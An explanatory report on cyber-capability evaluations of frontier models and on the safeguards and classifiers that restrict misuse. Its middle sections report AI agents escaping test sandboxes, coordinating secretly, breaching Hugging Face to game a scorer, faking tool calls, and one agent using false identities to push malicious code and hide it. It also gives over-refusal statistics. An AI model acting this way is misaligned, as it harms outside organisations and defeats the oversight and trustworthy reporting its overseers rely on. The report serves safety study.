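- **SRE-Bench** requires a model to work out what a program does without its source code. It uses 19 privately written programs, so the answers were never public. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. On the first attempt, the figures were 88.0% and 55.9%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.
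- **Sandbox Bench** has 22 targets similar to components of OpenAI's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. OpenAI has further layers of protection around such components, so these successes don't mean that Astra could break into the company.
- **SEC-bench Pro** tests whether a model can find flaws in large, complicated programs. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) reports that the tests themselves uncovered three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. OpenAI found that the public marking program often couldn't tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, which put a ceiling on scores, so it added an AI agent to check the reasoning. An Astra score under the new marking is not comparable with a score from the old one.

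### Experts watching Astra attack real software

The strongest evidence for the Critical designation came from OpenAI's own security experts, who tested Astra on widely used software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the target's source code and some standard research tools. Astra also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI agents that work on parts of a task in parallel.

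In ordinary security research with AI, a person points the model towards a promising part of the software and stops it from wasting time. OpenAI allowed the experts to intervene for safety and check whether an exploit worked, but prohibited them from offering ideas or influencing the direction of the research. Under these conditions, Astra succeeded against both targets that OpenAI describes.

| Target | Result | Time |
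|---|---|---|
| Browser, test build | Found several unknown flaws and used them to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer | 29 hours |
| Browser, official stable release | Adapted the exploit so that it worked on the public product | 12 more hours |
| Operating system, hardened configuration | Found several unknown flaws and used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control | Within 12 hours |

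After Astra's first browser success, the experts discovered that the test build lacked some of the public product's protections, so the result didn't show that Astra could break a hardened browser. Its later success against the stable release largely resolves that doubt. The experts had to ask Astra to adapt its exploit, but this request gave it a new target but no technical hints.

Elapsed time is a poor guide to the cost of the attacks. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the 41-hour browser test, they would have done more than 2,600 hours of work in total. OpenAI doesn't say how much computing the attacks used, so readers can't tell whether a small criminal group could afford to repeat them.

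OpenAI retired VulnLMP, the test it used for GPT-5.5, before assessing Astra. GPT-5.5 produced no complete exploit even with people redirecting its campaigns, while Astra produced complete exploits without technical direction. The change in test conditions alone is unlikely to explain this difference, although Astra may have had more computing power.

Two targets may not be enough to show that a model meets OpenAI's threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes a browser and an operating system in detail but doesn't say how many other hardened targets its experts tried or how many runs failed. Both are demanding choices because their makers invest heavily in security, and billions of people depend on such products. But success against two targets doesn't establish a success rate across hardened systems in general.

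OpenAI is withholding the product names and technical details because some systems may still be vulnerable, and it has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. This is the responsible choice, but for now outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement of how well protected the targets were.

### Irregular's broader test

Irregular's result is relevant to the question of breadth. The company tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a collection of 226 challenges on real phones, databases and other current systems. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Every model has the same goal, starting access, tools and budget, and succeeds only by retrieving a hidden piece of text that becomes available when it reaches the goal.

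FrontierCyber sets a target but lets the model choose how to reach it, which avoids two problems with other tests. A puzzle or a known flaw comes with a solution that the model may have seen. An open hunt for flaws uses real software, but its results depend on which software the researchers choose and when they look. FrontierCyber's drawback is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether anyone can solve it. Irregular estimates the difficulty from things like how complex the system is, how closely experts have already examined it and how strong its protections are.

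Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 15% | 38% |

The jump from Sol to Astra is much larger than the one Irregular found between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws that Sol found. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. It took control of a widely used database program and changed text messages on an up-to-date phone through an app that had permission only to read them.

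The difficulty labels may not be accurate. Success should fall as difficulty rises, but Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular acknowledges that any single estimate may be wrong and recommends judging a model on the whole collection of challenges.

The Elite result also doesn't rule out that Astra can solve some challenges at that level. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would fail all seven about 6% of the time, if the challenges were independent. But solving none of the seven does make it unlikely that Astra can solve most Elite challenges.

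Irregular judged overall that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra reached 100% on Irregular's tasks for finding and exploiting flaws, but it was only slightly better than its predecessor, Sol, at evading detection, averaging 52% on those tasks compared with Sol's 51%.

### Why OpenAI and Irregular reached different results

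OpenAI reports that Astra carried out complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, while Irregular reports no complete attacks on any fully hardened target. Both reports can be right because the two groups gave Astra different tasks under different conditions.

One difference between OpenAI's and Irregular's tests is that Irregular switched off the browser's content sandbox, the layer that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Astra wrote a working exploit for a browser's script engine in Irregular's tests too, but with the sandbox off, this didn't show whether it could successfully attack a fully hardened browser. In OpenAI's test, Astra had to get through the sandbox and did.

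Astra may also have had more resources in OpenAI's test, where it had dozens of subagents, web access and more than a day to work on a single product. Irregular ran its evaluations without public internet access and had to spread its effort across 226 challenges. Its assessment doesn't give the time or token budget for each challenge, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from resources. More computing time often improves a model's results, so a failure under a small budget would not contradict a success under a large one.

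OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI applies the word to a stable browser release and to an operating system in a hardened configuration. Irregular refers to "fully hardened" targets but doesn't define the term or list the targets. A product that OpenAI would call hardened may fall into Irregular's Hard category, where Astra solved 39% of the challenges. Luck and differences between versions of Astra could also have contributed.

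Published information isn't enough to determine which explanation matters most. Once the browser's maker has fixed the flaws in newer versions, Irregular or another outside group could find out by running Astra against the same release OpenAI used, with the same budget, every protection on, and no access to OpenAI's exploit. If Astra failed, that would show its earlier success was hard to repeat, and if it succeeded, that would show Irregular's set-up had hidden an important ability.

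In the decision about safeguards, Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests should count for more than its failures in Irregular's, because a model that has broken a hardened browser has shown that it can. Irregular's results are better evidence of how often an attacker should expect to succeed, and Astra failed most of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges. The published evidence clearly shows that Astra can develop serious zero-day exploits by itself, but whether it can do so against "many hardened systems" is still partly a judgement. OpenAI was right to make that judgement cautiously, since waiting for a longer list of broken products could have led to very serious harm.

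None of the published tests shows Astra running a complete operation against a well-defended organisation. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Those are large gains on planned scenarios, but the evasion results are a reason not to assume they would carry over to a network with an alert security team.

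### Comparing models from different companies

The best public comparison of different companies' models covers two from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and the unreleased Mythos Preview. How far apart they seem depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's expert puzzles, average success | 73% | 66.7% |
| UK AISI's 32-step company network, first published result | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
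| The same network, May 2026 | 6 of 10, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| UK AISI's industrial network, "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10, newer checkpoint | Not solved before release |
| ExploitBench flaws that ended in full control | 18 of 41 | 1 of 41 |

On the puzzles, the gap is well within the margin of error. On the company network, Mythos Preview looks better, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. If the two models were equally good, the nine successes in May would still split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. Only ExploitBench shows a gap too large to be explained by chance. Judged by the puzzle scores alone, the models would have seemed equal, although one was far better at turning a known flaw into control of a browser component.

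Evaluators should look at where a model fails. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint didn't complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network. AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part and never reached the industrial equipment, the main focus of the test, so the result didn't show that it couldn't attack such equipment. The later checkpoint got past the office computers and completed the whole simulation.

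On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws in May, and Astra did so on all 41 by September. These results don't rank the two models fairly, because OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, counted the best of five attempts and suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers. Astra is probably stronger, since it also did well on newer flaws and real software, but the size of the difference is unknown.

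There is even less basis for ranking Astra against Anthropic's later models or Google's. Irregular and OpenAI's written account both compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These comparisons measure OpenAI's progress and can't show whether Mythos 5, its successors or a Gemini model would do better. All nine models in UK AISI's April results for the company network came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so those results don't provide a comparison with Google's models either.

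A fair ranking would require one evaluator to test all the models under the same conditions and at about the same time. Irregular warns that results from June and September on the same challenges aren't comparable, because flaws may have become public in between. Some of this testing may not be public. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that American agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. Classified testing can use sensitive targets that no company would publish, but customers and outside researchers may never see how the models compared.

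## Keeping the tests from causing harm

A cybersecurity test can harm people who have nothing to do with it, because the model being tested carries out an attack. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off its filters, often choose a checkpoint that refuses less, supply hacking tools and let the model work for hours or days. A biology test mostly produces text that someone would still have to act on, but in a cybersecurity test, the isolation of the test environment may be all that keeps the model from reaching a stranger's computer. In July 2026, that isolation failed at OpenAI, and its agents broke into Hugging Face.

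### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent receives a known flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies two models. The main one was an internal research model that the company never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off.

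Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI let the agents fetch the software packages they needed from a shared internal store. The store could reach the internet, and it had flaws that nobody knew about. Agents found those flaws and used them to get out of the sandbox through the store. They also worked out how to leave messages for one another there, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

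OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on Sol.

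The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Only a small share of the agents found the board. But of the 533 that were active on it when the attack began to spread rapidly, more than 90% joined in. One agent's discovery could redirect hundreds of others, so testing a single agent alone would have revealed little about the risk.

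### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to how much OpenAI had seen beforehand. OpenAI's own timeline includes these events:

- **26 May:** Agents in training used the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
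- **5 July:** After the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had used.
- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, through a different flaw.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know on 5 and 6 July how significant the message board was. They repaired a broken server, but the behaviour that had broken it continued.

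Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's decisive alarm came on 19 July, over a separate attack on the company's own systems. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks can't be done. According to OpenAI, no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given some agents very large budgets, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

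The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw, well above 22%. If they are right, models have probably been getting some correct answers by another route. In that case, the broken tasks made ExploitGym a worse measure of capability as well as a more dangerous test.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imagined scorer worked so they could fool it.

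OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe. Both reports treat the attack as reward hacking, in which a model gets credit in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Neither describes damaging Hugging Face as a goal.

OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward. This kind of probing became more common over part of one training run for the internal model.

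The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, and a reader discussing the LessWrong copy of the investigation asked for its name.

The outside account has limits of its own. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed their seven questions with the company, which set the period covered and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They found no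 case of Sol lying about the evidence but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether the records are reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Until someone explains the difference, evaluators should keep a record of network traffic and commands on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

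### Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI developers.

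A misconfigured network explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why the agent attacked it. The two are easier to separate in UK AISI's incident, because the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so these figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

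In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

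The test set-up contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI's account of the same tests, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but didn't tell them how they could use the internet. However, some agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI is unsure whether or when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

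According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the developers' incidents were stunts to show off powerful products. That explanation is hard to apply to a government institute, which doesn't sell models.

### What a safer test needs

The table lists the main controls alongside the failures that prompted them. It draws on accounts from OpenAI and UK AISI, and some of the controls were still under development when those accounts were published.

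| Control | What happened without it | New practice |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI's agents shared one package store and one set of credentials for it | OpenAI runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls |
| Restricted network | OpenAI blocked the direct route to the internet but left an indirect one | OpenAI bars both routes for high-risk work, apart from a cached service for specific tasks. UK AISI requires a justification for any internet access |
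| Protected checkpoints | OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same model family running six days after staff had reported the family shut down | OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed other copies and began changing the encryption keys |
| Live monitoring | General security alarms revealed both incidents, days after they began | OpenAI's monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and aim to alert staff within 30 minutes. UK AISI is adding monitors that can block an action |
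| A person who can stop the run | OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue | Staff can end a run, and should pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false |
| Duties on outside testers | UK AISI gave agents no explicit rules for using the internet | OpenAI promised its testing partners recommended controls for high-risk work |

The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable of these. In June, the people at OpenAI who could have stopped the run looked at the evidence and decided not to. Now they should pause if they are unsure. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a run automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

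Live monitoring has little effect on what a test measures. A monitor that watches for traffic leaving the test network can stay on, unlike a filter on harmful requests, because it doesn't interfere with anything the agent is supposed to do. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim comes from replaying an incident OpenAI had already studied, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of escape.

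The controls also have to cover models that the public will never use. Only a few OpenAI staff used the internal research model, so a safety process tied to release would not have covered it. For Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use in which the model acts as an agent, including training and evaluation. It also plans alignment evaluations for models used only internally or to train other models.

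The last row in the table is the weakest, because a recommendation doesn't oblige a testing partner to do anything. A developer could make it binding by requiring certain conditions before handing over a model with its filters off: a written list of permitted targets, a named person watching the run, a tested way to stop it and a deadline for reporting anything that gets out. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to independent investigators. Irregular has promised a white paper on containment problems, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

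### Testing whether a model stays within bounds

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to find out whether a model would do the same thing again. The test surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with honeypots, decoy targets that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. The safeguards recorded what happened but didn't intervene. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave separate figures for going beyond the authorised target, 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

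A drop from 56% to zero is a real improvement on this test, but how much it shows about rare failures depends on the number of runs, which OpenAI didn't report in its post. A model that attacks an out-of-scope target once in every 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure. If a developer launched 20,000 agents with that failure rate, as it might for a large evaluation, about 20 would attack an out-of-scope target. In July, one agent's message board was enough to draw in hundreds of other agents.

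The test also resembles an incident OpenAI had just studied, and OpenAI had worked particularly hard to make Astra respect restrictions and stay within scope. Astra might have recognised that it was being tested, too. Evidence from a different situation is therefore more informative, and it was less favourable. AISI published simulations on 28 September in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported a rate of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version with its cyber filters off, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

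Both results can be right. OpenAI's test placed decoys in the infrastructure around a task, while the simulated attacks that Socket describes targeted the maintainers of open-source software and involved false identities. Astra may have learned to leave the surrounding infrastructure alone without learning a general rule about staying in scope. A developer should therefore treat a result of zero as applying only to the kind of target tested, and keep the containment in place.

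### What isolation costs

UK AISI allowed internet access in its testing with good reason, because real attackers look things up, download tools and exploit careless people, and a model that can do none of this may look weaker than it is. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, which may be one reason it found less capability than OpenAI's own experts did. If a test without internet access leads a developer to underrate a model, the resulting harm comes after release.

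Simulation recovers some of the lost realism. UK AISI's September tests let Astra attempt a supply-chain attack without involving a real maintainer. But a simulated internet is smaller and tidier than the real one, so a model may recognise it as a test.

Some precautions involve no such trade-off. Checking that every task has a legitimate solution makes a test safer and more accurate, and UK AISI is adding that check. Giving each agent its own package store would cost money but leave the agent's task unchanged. Clear instructions also help. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Evaluators should check that such a prompt doesn't also lower the capability score, most simply by running part of the test with and without it.

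A sealed network with local copies of the necessary tools is enough for most capability questions. If a test needs the live internet, the evaluator can run only a few agents at a time, allow only the sites they need, and have someone watch them. These precautions make large samples slow and expensive to collect, so the most realistic tests will tend to have the widest margins of error.

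## Building safeguards and measuring what they block

When tests show that a model needs safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic combine several, because each sometimes lets through a harmful request or blocks a legitimate one.

### One request through OpenAI's layers

Suppose a graduate student asks GPT-6 Astra why her experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. She may be working on a vaccine, but OpenAI lists this kind of troubleshooting among the dual-use help it restricts for ordinary users. Her request can run into four safeguards:

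1. **The model's own refusal.** OpenAI trained Astra to decline some biology requests outright and to answer others only in part, leaving out the risky detail.
2. **A topic classifier.** This fast program checks whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, without judging whether it is harmful. A question about tax law would go no further, but the student's question goes on to the next check.
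3. **A reasoning monitor.** This slower model compares Astra's answer with a written list of threats and blocks the answer if it is too risky.
4. **Action against the account.** If the student keeps asking, OpenAI's systems may give her account a closer automated review, and sometimes a person looks at it. OpenAI can then monitor her more closely, invite her to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban her.

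The topic classifier and the reasoning monitor together form OpenAI's misuse monitor.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use work that the standard one allows, so the same request can get different answers depending on the account.

Many people use Astra through another company's app. That company can attach an identifier to each of its users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

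### Reading the model's internal state

A language model turns text into large sets of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its next word. An activation classifier detects patterns in these numbers that tend to appear when the model processes harmful content. Developers train the classifier on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Running it takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

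OpenAI uses activation classifiers in higher-risk settings to monitor Astra while it writes. If one detects a worrying pattern, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then resumes or ends. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, use a similar approach. A probe reads the activations for all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which blocks or allows the conversation based partly on the probe's result (system card for both models, Anthropic, 2026).

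### When layers fail on the same requests

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and a monitor fails to catch 10% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the monitor misses exactly the requests that the model fails to refuse, 10% get through, the same as with no monitor.

Two safeguards will miss some of the same harmful requests if they are trained on the same examples or can be fooled by the same disguise. A convincing story about a vaccine project could fool both the model and a monitor that reads the same conversation. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike. Separate training doesn't guarantee this, so a developer can check by running the monitor on the harmful requests that the model answered. A monitor that does well on harmful requests in general may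 do badly on these.

Combining independent safeguards also blocks more legitimate requests. If the model and the monitor each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 4%.

The topic classifier and the reasoning monitor work in sequence, which has the opposite effect. They block a request only if both flag it, which reduces false alarms, but requests that the topic classifier misses never reach the monitor. If the classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and the monitor catches 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. OpenAI reduces this risk by using more than one topic classifier and sending the monitor anything that any of them flags.

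### Drawing the line in dual-use work

A filter needs a policy that defines what it should block. The examples below combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. Developers may allow some of the restricted work for verified users.

| Field | Permitted | Restricted | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Explaining how a vaccine works | Troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus | Helping to make a biological weapon |
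| Cybersecurity | Scanning source code for flaws and repairing them | Turning a flaw into a working exploit | Writing ransomware |

The middle column is the difficult one. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic splits dual-use cybersecurity work into high-risk and low-risk groups, and its safeguards respond differently to each. In biology, a request's subject is a poor guide to its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

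A developer can instead ask who usually makes a particular kind of request. Claude Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive it. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that checking source code is a normal part of writing secure software, while searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can let attackers through, since they can download the source code of open-source software, and it can block defenders, who sometimes have to examine a product whose maker won't share its code.

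Anthropic then adds a safety margin by also blocking requests that are very likely harmless but close to harmful ones. A wider margin blocks more disguised attacks, but also more harmless requests from students.

Anthropic changes what its classifier blocks by rewriting a set of rules it calls the classifier's constitution. For its August 2026 biology update, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, produced training examples to match them, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

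### How Anthropic's classifiers have changed

When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a restricted request, Anthropic's apps send the request to a less capable model and tell the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Developers using the API get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they set up a fallback themselves.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Blocks exploits and a broad range of other offensive work | Blocks almost everything |
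| Opus 5 | Allows the search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs; blocks exploits | Biology questions don't trigger a fallback |
| Fable 5 after the August update | No change in this update | Allows most health and educational questions; blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Allows the search for flaws but blocks exploits; 60% fewer false alarms than before | Reserves Mythos 5.1's advanced abilities for an access programme |

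The figures for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now lets Fable answer. The drop is a useful measure of how broad the first filter was, but it doesn't measure how many more harmful requests the narrower filter misses.

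The cybersecurity filter was also broad, and it was very effective against undisguised attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, after an average of 27 turns. This delay suggests that a harmful project may become recognisable only once it is under way. An attacker who hid the purpose of the work would be harder to catch.

Anthropic says Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. On the FrontierBench test, they triggered 5% of the time, compared with 42% for Fable 5's. According to thezvi, GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never triggered on the same test.

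thezvi also points out an inconsistency in biology. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology tests, yet only Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, blocks biology questions. Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 5 makes plans too elaborate and wastes time checking its own work. thezvi doubts that this would hold back a competent user, who could give it better instructions.

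The objection matters more now that Fable 5's blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. This fallback protects the public only to the extent that Opus 5 is less dangerous than Fable 5. If thezvi is right that the two are close, the filter inconveniences biologists but does little to hinder attackers. Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can.

### Two kinds of error

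SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of harmful requests that got through was about half of Sol's. Astra's safeguards also blocked more benign requests, 4.7% compared with 1% for Sol.

OpenAI ran its own biology test on the models without their monitors.

| Test | Successful result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
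|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, requests designated for refusal | Refused | Not reported | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, benign requests | Allowed | Not reported | 99% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI, severe requests | Safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, dual-use requests | Safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI, benign requests | No unnecessary refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In both tests, Astra was stricter than Sol with dangerous requests and also refused more harmless ones. In its launch overview, OpenAI says that Astra improved on both counts across its general safety tests. For biology, however, OpenAI acknowledges a slight increase in over-refusal, and SecureBio's results suggest a larger one.

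The gap between 82.9% and 99.8% most likely arose because SecureBio and OpenAI used different questions and scored the responses differently. Otherwise it would be alarming, because adding monitors should make a model refuse more. SecureBio counted a response as a refusal if safeguards blocked it or a panel of AI models judged that it didn't really answer the question. OpenAI counted any safe response as a success, which could include a helpful answer with the dangerous part left out.

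When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers that got through varied considerably in risk. Some of the 17.1% may be fairly harmless, and one could be serious. A developer should therefore have experts grade the failures, as well as counting them.

### One million requests

Even a false-alarm rate of 4.7% affects many people when a model is widely used. Suppose Astra receives one million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its safeguards work as well as they did in SecureBio's test. The 100 is made up, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the real number and OpenAI may not know it either.

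| Result | At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates | At Astra's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 66 | 83 |
| Harmful requests allowed | 34 | 17 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 47,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped | About 150 | About 570 |

Almost all the requests the safeguards block are legitimate, because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones. Moving from Sol's rates to Astra's stops 17 more harmful requests and blocks 37,000 more legitimate ones.

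Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A pupil who can't get an answer about cells loses a minute and can look it up elsewhere, while a drug researcher may lose a tool she needs every day. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need tailored help repeatedly, so a single answer that gets past the classifier is unlikely to be enough. The stakes in biology are high enough to justify many false alarms, but the developer should try to reduce them by improving the classifier before relaxing the threshold for blocking.

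### From test rates to real traffic

The table would be a poor forecast of what happens in ChatGPT. Test questions are usually harder than ordinary ones, because developers learn little from easy questions. OpenAI's test of its misuse monitor, for instance, includes borderline conversations from real use, cases from its investigators and invented examples of misuse that OpenAI hasn't yet seen. Everyday biology questions may look less like misuse than SecureBio's benign ones, in which case Astra would block fewer than 4.7% of them. Real attackers may also disguise their requests better than testers do, which would let more than 17.1% through.

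A model can fail far more often on a hard test than in ordinary use. On OpenAI's hard test for harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke the rules. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies might break the same rules, roughly one three-hundredth of the test figure. Most conversations have nothing to do with harassment, so the model rarely has a chance to fail. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

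Labels can also be wrong. GPT-5.5's score on hateful content fell to 86.8%, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

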